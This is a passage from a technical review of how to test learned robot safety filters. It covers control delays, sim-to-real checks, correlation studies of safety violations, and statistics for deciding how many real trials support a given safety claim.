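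Running the filter on board removes the delay from the connection, but other delays remain. Yoo and colleagues' filter takes 9.2 ms per decision, not counting the wait for the next image or the time the motors take to respond. The computer may also slow down when it gets hot or when other programs are using it.

#### What to measure

Li mentions control delays as a possible source of error but reports no measurements of them. A useful set would include:

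- the time from a change in front of the camera to a change in the robot's movement, with the longest delay as well as the average
- the longest gap between usable frames, because ten separate dropped frames do less harm than ten in a row
- both of these again after an hour of normal work, with all the robot's other software running
- the distance the robot travels after someone disconnects the camera, stops the filter program or switches off the wireless link

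The team should then add the recorded delays and gaps to the simulator and repeat the tests. If the collision rate jumps, the original result depended on the simulated robot responding faster than the real one. The team could also add delay on the real robot until the filter starts to fail, which would show how much extra delay it can tolerate.

### A check before the first real trial

A policy trained in an inaccurate simulator can cause a collision on the real robot. Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, tried to detect mismatches between simulation and reality before running a new policy on an ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot. They recorded ten runs of an existing safe policy on the real robot, then used the recordings to decide whether the new policy, trained in simulation, was ready.

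The check uses several critics, which are networks that estimate how much reward the robot will collect from a given state and action. Each critic *Q_i* has a target *y_i*, made up of the immediate reward plus its own discounted estimate for the next step. On data from the familiar simulator settings, training reduces the usual error, (*Q_i* − *y_i*)². On data from settings outside that range, such as a heavier robot, it also reduces

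exp(−(Q_i − y_i)² / 2δ²),

where δ is a constant. This term is largest when the critic matches its target, so training pushes the critics away from their targets in unfamiliar conditions. The aim is for them to agree about familiar data and disagree about everything else. The team measures the variance of their estimates on the ten real recordings and blocks the new policy if it exceeds a threshold.

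The first policy had trained with up to 1 kg added to or removed from the robot's body. It walked stably in simulation, but the critics' outputs differed too much on the real recordings, so the check blocked it. Danesh and colleagues widened the range to 3 kg, trained the policy for another 1,000 steps and recalculated the threshold, and the new version passed. After widening the range of floor friction in the same way, they ran 60-second trials on concrete, carpet and coated terrazzo, and tested the robot with a 3 kg load. The robot completed every run without failure.

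The successful trials show that the approved policy worked, but not that the check was necessary. The team reports no hardware run of the blocked version, so the check may have blocked it wrongly. But in a simulated benchmark, where ignoring the check was harmless, greater disagreement was associated with lower reward.

The policy also used only measurements of the robot's own movement, with no camera. Extending the idea to a perception-based filter seems worthwhile. A person could steer the humanoid slowly past some bins while the team checked whether a set of critics gave similar outputs for the real images. This test might have revealed the camera filter's problems before the eight collisions happened.

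However, ten careful runs don't include the places a new policy might go. Agreement also doesn't prove that the critics are right, as the M&M bags suggest. The check is therefore more useful for rejecting a policy than for approving one.

### Most correlation studies count successes

Several research groups have tested whether simulators rank robot policies correctly. They usually report Pearson's correlation, *r*, which is 1 when the simulated and real scores lie on a rising straight line, even if the simulated scores are far from the real ones.

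*SimFoundry* (2026) provides a good example. It tested three policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. On a dish-stacking task, their success rates were:

| Policy | Simulation | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| π₀ | 34% | 100% |
| π₀.₅ | 64% | 100% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 0% | 40% |

The correlation is 0.88, although a policy that never failed on the robot had a success rate of 34% in simulation. Another common measure, mean maximum rank violation, penalizes only errors in how the simulator ranks the policies. For each policy, it takes the largest gap in real performance between that policy and any other that the simulator misranks relative to it, then averages these gaps. It is zero here because the simulator's only ranking error was to separate two policies that tied on the robot.

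Learned video models can also give useful rankings of policies. *WorldEval* (2025) used one to generate videos of what would happen under each policy's actions, and the results correlated strongly with those of more than 1,000 real trials. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* also used a learned model as its simulator. It found strong positive correlations between simulated and real results on four tasks, with 20 matched starting positions per task.

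Simulated results can now predict real results even for some soft objects. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) used a plush toy, a rope and a T-shaped block, and its lowest correlation between simulated and real results was 0.897. This weakens the argument that a filter can learn about soft objects only from real recordings, though a plush toy is still much simpler than an open bag of sweets.

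Some strong correlations between simulated and real results rest on very few policies. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026), a simulated benchmark of 120 tasks, put four policies in the same order as RoboArena, which ranks policies by having people compare their performance on real robots. A random order would match 1 time in 24. RoboLab also records dropped objects, gripper collisions and grasps of the wrong object, but Yang and colleagues compared only simulated success with the real-world scores, so the result doesn't show whether the simulator predicts those errors on real robots.

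A video model can also show a task succeeding when the real robot would have failed, according to *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to judge robot behaviour. The survey describes one evaluation that ran policies inside Google's Veo video model, including under conditions chosen to provoke failures, and reports that people still scored the success of each run.

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* cautions against treating task success as direct evidence of safety. For example, a robot can knock over several cups and still succeed at putting the right one on the right shelf.

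### When researchers counted safety violations

*MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared safety violations in simulation and on a real Franka arm, using three policies and two tasks. In the clutter task, the arm had to pick an object out of crowded tableware without dropping or toppling anything. In the drawer task, it had to open a drawer without knocking over objects in the way. Both in simulation and on the robot, each policy attempted each task 30 times in a familiar scene and 30 times after the target's appearance was changed or the objects were moved, for a total of 360 runs in simulation and 360 on the robot.

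The correlation between simulation and reality was 0.91 for task success and 0.88 for success without a violation. For the violation rate, it was 0.09, which means practically no relationship. Adding up the three policies gives these numbers of runs with a violation:

| Task and scene | Simulation | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Clutter, familiar | 0 of 90 | 4 of 90 |
| Clutter, changed | 0 of 90 | 53 of 90 |
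| Drawer, familiar | 27 of 90 | 29 of 90 |
| Drawer, changed | 19 of 90 | 37 of 90 |

In the familiar drawer scene, the violation totals in simulation and on the robot nearly match, but the results for individual policies differ widely. GR00T N1.6 had violations in 12 simulated runs and 21 real ones, while the other two policies had fewer violations on the robot than in simulation. In the changed drawer scene, the ranking of the policies in simulation was the exact reverse of their ranking on the robot. GR00T had the most violations in simulation (9 of 30) and the fewest on the robot (4 of 30).

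The high correlation for safe success is limited evidence that simulation predicts safety, because safe success also depends on finishing the task. In the changed clutter scene, π₀.₅ finished 18 of 30 simulated runs, all without a violation. On the robot, it finished 27 runs, 14 of them with a violation.

Part of the disagreement may come from how Peng and colleagues measured violations. In simulation, a program checked the exact position of every object, while a person judged the real runs. They also matched the simulated and real scenes only approximately and used one scene per task. A strict judge might account for a few extra violations, but is unlikely to account for 53 on the robot when there were none in simulation.

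These experiments tested policies without filters, so they don't directly measure how well simulation predicts a filter's performance. But in the simulated clutter scene, any filter that caused no violations itself would have had a 0% violation rate, even one that did nothing. Those runs also contained no failures to train a filter on.

Simulation therefore looks useful for identifying competent policies, but much less dependable for identifying dangerous ones. This is a bigger problem for filters than for policies, because a filter's whole purpose is to prevent violations.

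### What a paired test of a filter would need

In a paired test, each real run has a simulated counterpart with the same starting conditions. The team should test with the filter on and off, both in simulation and on the robot. The runs without the filter show whether the two tests are equally difficult. Such runs would have revealed the mismatch in Li's layouts before any filters were compared. Yoo and colleagues come closest to this design, since they used the same policies and sites in both settings, with and without the filter.

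Matching the starting positions is fairly easy. In the soft-object experiments, software laid the simulated scene over the live camera picture, and an operator moved the real objects until the two lined up. People's movements are harder to match because a person doesn't walk exactly the same way each time. A soft dummy on a motorised rail would repeat its path, but it wouldn't react to the robot as a person would.

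The simulation and the robot tests also need the same definition of failure. A simulator can register a 0.1 N contact that someone watching a video would probably miss. The team could put force sensors on the dummy and the obstacles, then count contact as a failure above a force that both the simulator and the sensors can detect.

The tests should include new materials, slippery floors, poor lighting and the delays measured on the robot. They should also include scenes that the simulator rates as safe. If the team tests only the simulator's most dangerous scenes in the laboratory, it will miss hazards that the simulator leaves out, as the simulator did with the clutter.

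Before the real trials, the team should fix the filter's settings and write down a prediction for each layout. Suppose the team simulates each of 40 layouts 100 times, and the simulated robot collides in 5% of runs in 20 layouts and 40% of runs in the other 20. With one real run per layout, the team should expect one collision in the easier layouts and eight in the harder ones. If the real robot has nine collisions, five of them in the easier layouts, the total matches the prediction but the simulator substantially underestimated the risk in the easier layouts. The statistical analysis should pair each real run with the simulated runs of the same layout.

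Collisions alone provide little information, so the filter should also record its safety score and the clearance at every step, and the time of each intervention. The team can count misses and false interventions by replaying the recorded moments in the simulator, but the counts are convincing only if the simulator can first reproduce what the real robot did.

When the simulated and real results disagree, the same recordings can help locate the cause. The team can place the simulated camera at each position the real robot passed through and give the filter both the real image and the rendered one. If the scores differ, the problem is probably in the images. If the scores agree but the real robot stops later or turns less sharply, the team should check the delays, the motors and the floor.

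## How many real trials are enough?

Showing that a filter is safe may take thousands of real runs, even if training it takes very few. The filters below learned from very different kinds of data, but their developers tested them all on a small number of real runs.

| Filter and task | Training data | Real runs with the filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Yoo and colleagues, avoiding people and obstacles | About 1.5 million simulated steps per site, 12 million after augmentation | 90 |
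| Nakamura and colleagues, preventing spills | 1,300 real trajectories | 15 per policy |
| Li, avoiding bins | Simulation, then 157 real trajectories | 10 per filter, before and after fine-tuning |

The training figures are closer than they look, because a step is a single control decision and a trajectory is a whole run. The 1.5 million steps came from 4,800 simulated runs of about 310 steps each, less than four times as many runs as Nakamura and colleagues recorded. The tasks also differ too much for the table to show which approach needs the least data.

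Training and testing need different mixes of runs. The 150 deliberate spills among Nakamura and colleagues' recordings helped train the filter, but they can't show how often spills happen in normal use. A team also shouldn't use its test runs to choose a threshold or pick the best of several trained versions, because the score of whichever one it chooses will then be partly due to luck.

### What a clean record proves

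Suppose a filter fails in a fraction *p* of trials, and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chance of failure in the next. The probability of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is roughly 3/n. This is the upper limit on the failure rate with 95% confidence. A filter with a higher failure rate would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time.

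| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The map-based filter of Derajić and colleagues completed all ten real runs, but a filter that fails in a quarter of runs could do the same by chance. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) give the same limits for 20 and 50 trials and warn that these limits don't cover conditions outside the test.

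The usual standard-error formula, √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed failure rate and n is the number of trials, doesn't work here. With no failures it gives zero, as if ten clean runs proved that the filter never fails. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the Clopper–Pearson method to test policies whose inner workings the buyer can't inspect. After *k* failures, the method's upper limit is the failure rate at which *k* or fewer would occur only 5% of the time. Lin and colleagues' quadruped filter had one collision in 50 trials on a normal floor, so by this method its collision rate there could be as high as 9%.

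In the real trials by Yoo and colleagues, the filtered robot hit a person in 10 of 90 runs. The two-sided 95% interval for the collision rate is about 5% to 20%. This result is consistent with the simulation's prediction of 10.8%, but it would also have been consistent with a prediction of 6% or 19%.

GS and colleagues also count a run as a failure if the robot breaks a safety limit or doesn't finish its task, so a policy can't pass by stopping early. By that standard, Yoo and colleagues' filter failed in 28 of the 90 real runs, compared with 19 if only collisions count.

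### Telling two filters apart

With Li's camera filter, the robot collided in eight of ten runs before fine-tuning and five of ten after. The 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals for the collision rate overlap widely, at 44% to 97% before and 19% to 81% after. Overlap alone doesn't rule out a real improvement. But if the 13 collisions and 7 clean runs were split at random into two groups of ten, the first group would contain at least eight collisions about one time in six, so the difference could easily be luck.

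Slightly larger samples don't help much. In an example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), one policy succeeded in 15 of 18 trials and another in 11 of 17, which still leaves an 11% probability that the second policy is better. For success rates near 50%, Yang and colleagues put the margin of error at about 30 percentage points with ten trials and 10 points with 100.

To tell success rates of 60% and 70% apart, a team needs about 356 independent trials per policy, according to Gao and colleagues. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of finding one that isn't there. An approximate formula for the number of trials per policy is

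n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and 7.85 comes from the chosen 80% and 5%. It gives 353 here. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of trials.

Large effects can be detected with far fewer trials. In the Jenga experiment by Seo and colleagues, the earlier filter had 41 collapses in 50 replays and the new filter had four. The confidence intervals for those collapse rates, 69% to 91% and 2% to 19%, don't overlap, so 50 replays were plenty for that comparison.

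Testing both filters on the same layouts can also reduce the number of trials needed. McNemar's test ignores layouts where both filters collide or both succeed, and checks whether the remaining layouts favour one filter. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, Abuelsamen (2026) calculates that 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a 20-point gap, assuming the two policies get different results in 30% of pairs.

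Before fine-tuning, Li's camera filter collided in eight layouts and the lidar filter in three of the same ten. Depending on how those collisions overlapped, exactly one of the two filters collided in five, seven or nine layouts. If it was five, the lidar filter did better in all of them, and chance would produce a split that lopsided about 6% of the time. If it was nine, the lidar filter did better in seven and worse in two, which chance would match or exceed 18% of the time. Papers should therefore publish the result for each layout as well as the totals.

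Current practice falls well short of these numbers. Abuelsamen surveyed 113 studies of learned control for robot hands and found that ten was the most common number of real trials per condition among studies that reported one. Another 19 studies used a real robot but did not report the number of trials.

### From trials to hours

A buyer might reasonably want a learned filter's misses to meet the same hourly limit that machinery standards set for dangerous hardware failures. If failures occur at a constant rate *r*, the probability of none in *T* hours is e^(−rT). Setting this to 0.05 gives T ≈ 3/r. To show that a filter has fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, the upper limit for performance level d, a team would need about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. Running day and night, one robot would take 342 years to log those hours, and 1,000 robots would take about four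 months.

In most of those hours, nothing dangerous would happen. A team can shorten the test by staging only dangerous encounters, such as someone stepping in front of the robot, and then using

failures per hour = dangerous encounters per hour × probability of a miss in each encounter.

For a target of 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, the number of staged trials depends on how often such encounters occur in use:

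| Dangerous encounters in use | Highest acceptable miss rate | Staged trials needed, with no misses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 an hour | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| 1 every 100 hours | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 every 1,000 hours | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |

At two minutes each, 3,000 staged trials take 100 hours, which a laboratory can manage. Staging removes the wait between encounters, but the team still needs as many encounters as the robot would meet in 3 million hours of use.

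The calculation is only as accurate as the estimated encounter rate. Suppose a fleet runs its filter silently for 12,000 robot-hours and records 12 dangerous encounters. The best estimate is one every 1,000 hours, but the true rate could plausibly be 1.6 times as high. To allow for this, the team would need about 4,900 clean trials instead of 3,000. Even then, the limits on the encounter rate and the miss rate each have a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined result has only 90% confidence.

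The team also needs to know which kinds of encounter occur and how often. Suppose a filter misses 0.1% of people who approach upright in good light and 20% of people crouching in the dark. The overall miss rate is 0.3% if the crouching people make up 1% of encounters, and 0.7% if they make up 3%. A laboratory that tests only upright people in good light would report 0.1%.

The encounter rate can also change when the team switches the filter on or replaces the nominal policy, so silent running gives only a first estimate. The team should count encounters again during supervised use.

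### When 100 trials count as 27

GS and colleagues make their trials independent by resetting the simulator to a new random state before each run. Nobody can reset a real room this way, so if a glass door causes a perception error in one run, it will probably cause one in the next.

Statisticians often adjust for this with

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where *m* is the number of trials in each room and ρ is the correlation between results from the same room. Suppose a team runs ten trials in each of ten rooms, and ρ is 0.3. The 100 trials then carry about as much information as 27 independent ones. With no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 10%, not 3%. If every trial in a room always gave the same result, the 100 trials would be worth only ten.

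If no trial fails, we can't estimate ρ, because there are no failures to check for clustering within rooms. The cautious choice is then to count rooms instead of trials. One trial in each of 100 rooms is much better evidence about new rooms than ten trials in each of ten rooms.

Using the same operator or robot across trials has the same effect. An operator who has seen the filter fail on the left may start placing obstacles on the right without realising it. A single robot has one camera mount and one set of brakes, so its trials can't show how much robots of the same model differ. Longer runs don't solve the problem either, because, as Gao and colleagues point out, an episode of 1,000 steps still counts as one trial.

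What to count depends on the claim. Abuelsamen notes that a claim about unseen objects depends mainly on how many objects the team tests, and recommends testing 93 for a margin of error of 10 percentage points. Similarly, a claim about people depends mainly on how many people take part. Five people acted as moving obstacles in the real trials by Yoo and colleagues. Even if the robot had never hit any of them, the the share of people whom the filter regularly fails to avoid could still be as high as 45%.

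### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

Researchers have looked for ways to get more information from each real trial. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, developed SureSim, which uses a small set of real trials to correct the results of many simulated ones. The team pairs each real trial with a matching simulated one, then simulates many more. The estimate of real performance is

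average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) in the paired trials.

If a policy succeeds in 80% of simulated trials, and the robot's success rate in 60 paired trials is 8 percentage points lower than the simulator's, the robot's estimated success rate is 72%. This correction removes the error if the simulator always overestimates success by the same amount, but errors that vary from trial to trial are harder to remove.

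If the real and simulated scores have the same variance and a correlation of ρ, the variance of their differences is 2(1 − ρ) times the variance of the real scores. When that factor is greater than 1, the correction is noisier than the real results alone, so under these assumptions pairing helps only if ρ is above 0.5, however many simulations the team adds.

Badithela and colleagues tested the method on an arm picking up toy kitchen objects, with 60 paired trials in each experiment:

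| Policy | Correlation between paired results | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only to pick up a tomato | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| π₀, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| π₀, three starting positions | −0.05 | None |

The last two rows use the same policy and simulator. The fourth starting position was harder in both simulation and reality, which seems to account for most of the agreement between them. Without that position, the simulator could no longer predict which real trials would go well. So a team should check the correlation on the kinds of trial it cares about before building thousands of simulated scenes.

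These savings are for average task scores and may not carry over to rare safety failures. In the changed clutter scene tested by Peng and colleagues, the simulator recorded no violations, so its score was the same in every trial and couldn't help predict the real scores. Even if SureSim saved 25% of 3,000 trials, 2,250 would still be needed.

### Stopping early

A team can also save trials by using a sequential test, which accounts for repeated checks and lets the team stop as soon as the answer is clear. With an ordinary statistical test, checking the result after every trial makes a false positive more likely.

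Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, present one called N-SCORE. It compares two policies by updating an evidence score *X*, which starts at 1. After each pair of trials, the test multiplies *X* by

1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀),

where r₁ and r₀ are the new and old policies' scores, between 0 and 1. The test chooses ξ, also between 0 and 1, before it sees the pair's results. It declares the new policy better once *X* reaches 20. If the new policy is actually no better, the multiplier averages at most 1, and a theorem limits the chance of *X* ever reaching 20 to 1 in 20.

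With pass-or-fail scores and ξ fixed at 0.5, *X* is multiplied by 1.5 whenever only the new policy succeeds and by 0.5 whenever only the old one does. Testing can stop after the new policy has eight wins and no losses.

Snyder and colleagues applied several sequential tests to five real manipulation tasks for which 500 trials were originally planned. With pass-or-fail scores, the tests needed 376 to 426 trials. STEP, a test designed for such scores, needed the fewest. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) explains that the stated false-positive risk applies to the worst case, the pair of success rates hardest to distinguish from a real improvement.

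Giving partial credit for completed steps reduced the total to 286 trials with N-SCORE and 260 with another test. On an apple-cutting task, 50 pass-or-fail trials per policy weren't enough to distinguish the two policies, but 29 trials with partial credit were.

A filter test could use the smallest clearance in each run as its graded score, but the team also has to count collisions, because a filter that keeps further from obstacles on average may still hit more of them. This happened in one of the outdoor comparisons by Yoo and colleagues.

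Sequential testing can't reduce the number of trials needed to show that misses are very rare. Even a perfect filter needs about 3,000 trials to rule out a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, because a filter with that miss rate could too easily complete fewer trials without a miss. But sequential testing can reject bad filters quickly. A filter that misses 10% of encounters has a slightly better than even chance of missing at least once in the first seven trials.

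After a miss, the team may improve the filter and start again, but repeated attempts weaken the evidence. Suppose the team requires 59 clean trials to show a failure rate below 5%, and the filter's true rate is exactly 5%. The filter has about a 5% chance of passing. If the team makes ten attempts and its changes between them don't affect the failure rate, the chance of at least one pass is about 39%. Reports should therefore include the failed attempts.

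### Finding rare failures in simulation

Teams can also use simulators to search for failures that ordinary runs almost never produce. Gao and colleagues describe falsification, which looks for disturbances that make the robot fail, and adaptive stress testing, which looks for the most likely failure. Both methods can find dangerous scenes to try on the real robot, but neither provides a failure rate.

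Importance sampling can reduce the number of simulated runs needed to estimate a rare collision rate. Suppose a person steps out of a doorway just in front of the robot in 1 of every 10,000 normal runs, and the robot hits the person in 10% of those cases. The collision rate is 1 in 100,000, so ordinary simulation would need about 10 million runs to produce 100 collisions.

The team can instead make someone step out in half of all simulated runs. That is 5,000 times as often as in normal use, so each resulting collision counts as 1/5,000 of a collision. In 2,000 runs, about 1,000 people step out and the robot hits about 100 of them. The estimated collision rate is 100/5,000 divided by 2,000, which is again 1 in 100,000.

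This approach requires far fewer trials, but it depends on two numbers that could be wrong. The 1 in 10,000 figure must come from observing real doorways. The 10% figure comes from the simulator, so any sim-to-real gap affects it directly. A team that concentrates on doorways may also miss other hazards.

### Which claims a laboratory can support

A person who resets the scene after every run can manage a few hundred trials, and automation allows many more. Gao and colleagues describe AutoEval, a system that resets and scores a robot arm's trials by itself. One installation completed about 850 drawer trials a day, with three human interventions in 24 hours. At that pace, 3,000 trials would take less than four days and 30,000 about five weeks. A soft dummy on a motorised rail might allow similar automation for a mobile robot, but every trial would use the same room and the same dummy.

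| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The filter prevents most failures in a specific task | About 50 runs with the filter and 50 without, if the effect is large |
| One filter's success rate is 10 percentage points higher than another's | Several hundred trials per filter, or fewer with matched layouts |
| The filter misses fewer than 1% of staged approaches | About 300 independent trials without a miss |
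| The filter works in unfamiliar buildings | Trials in many buildings, with each building as the unit of analysis |
| The filter has fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour | Thousands or millions of staged encounters, plus data on how often each kind occurs in use |

Laboratory trials can support the first three claims for the conditions tested. They can't show how well the filter works in unfamiliar buildings, and staged encounters can't show how often people step in front of a robot in a hospital. Both have to be measured in the places where the robot will work.
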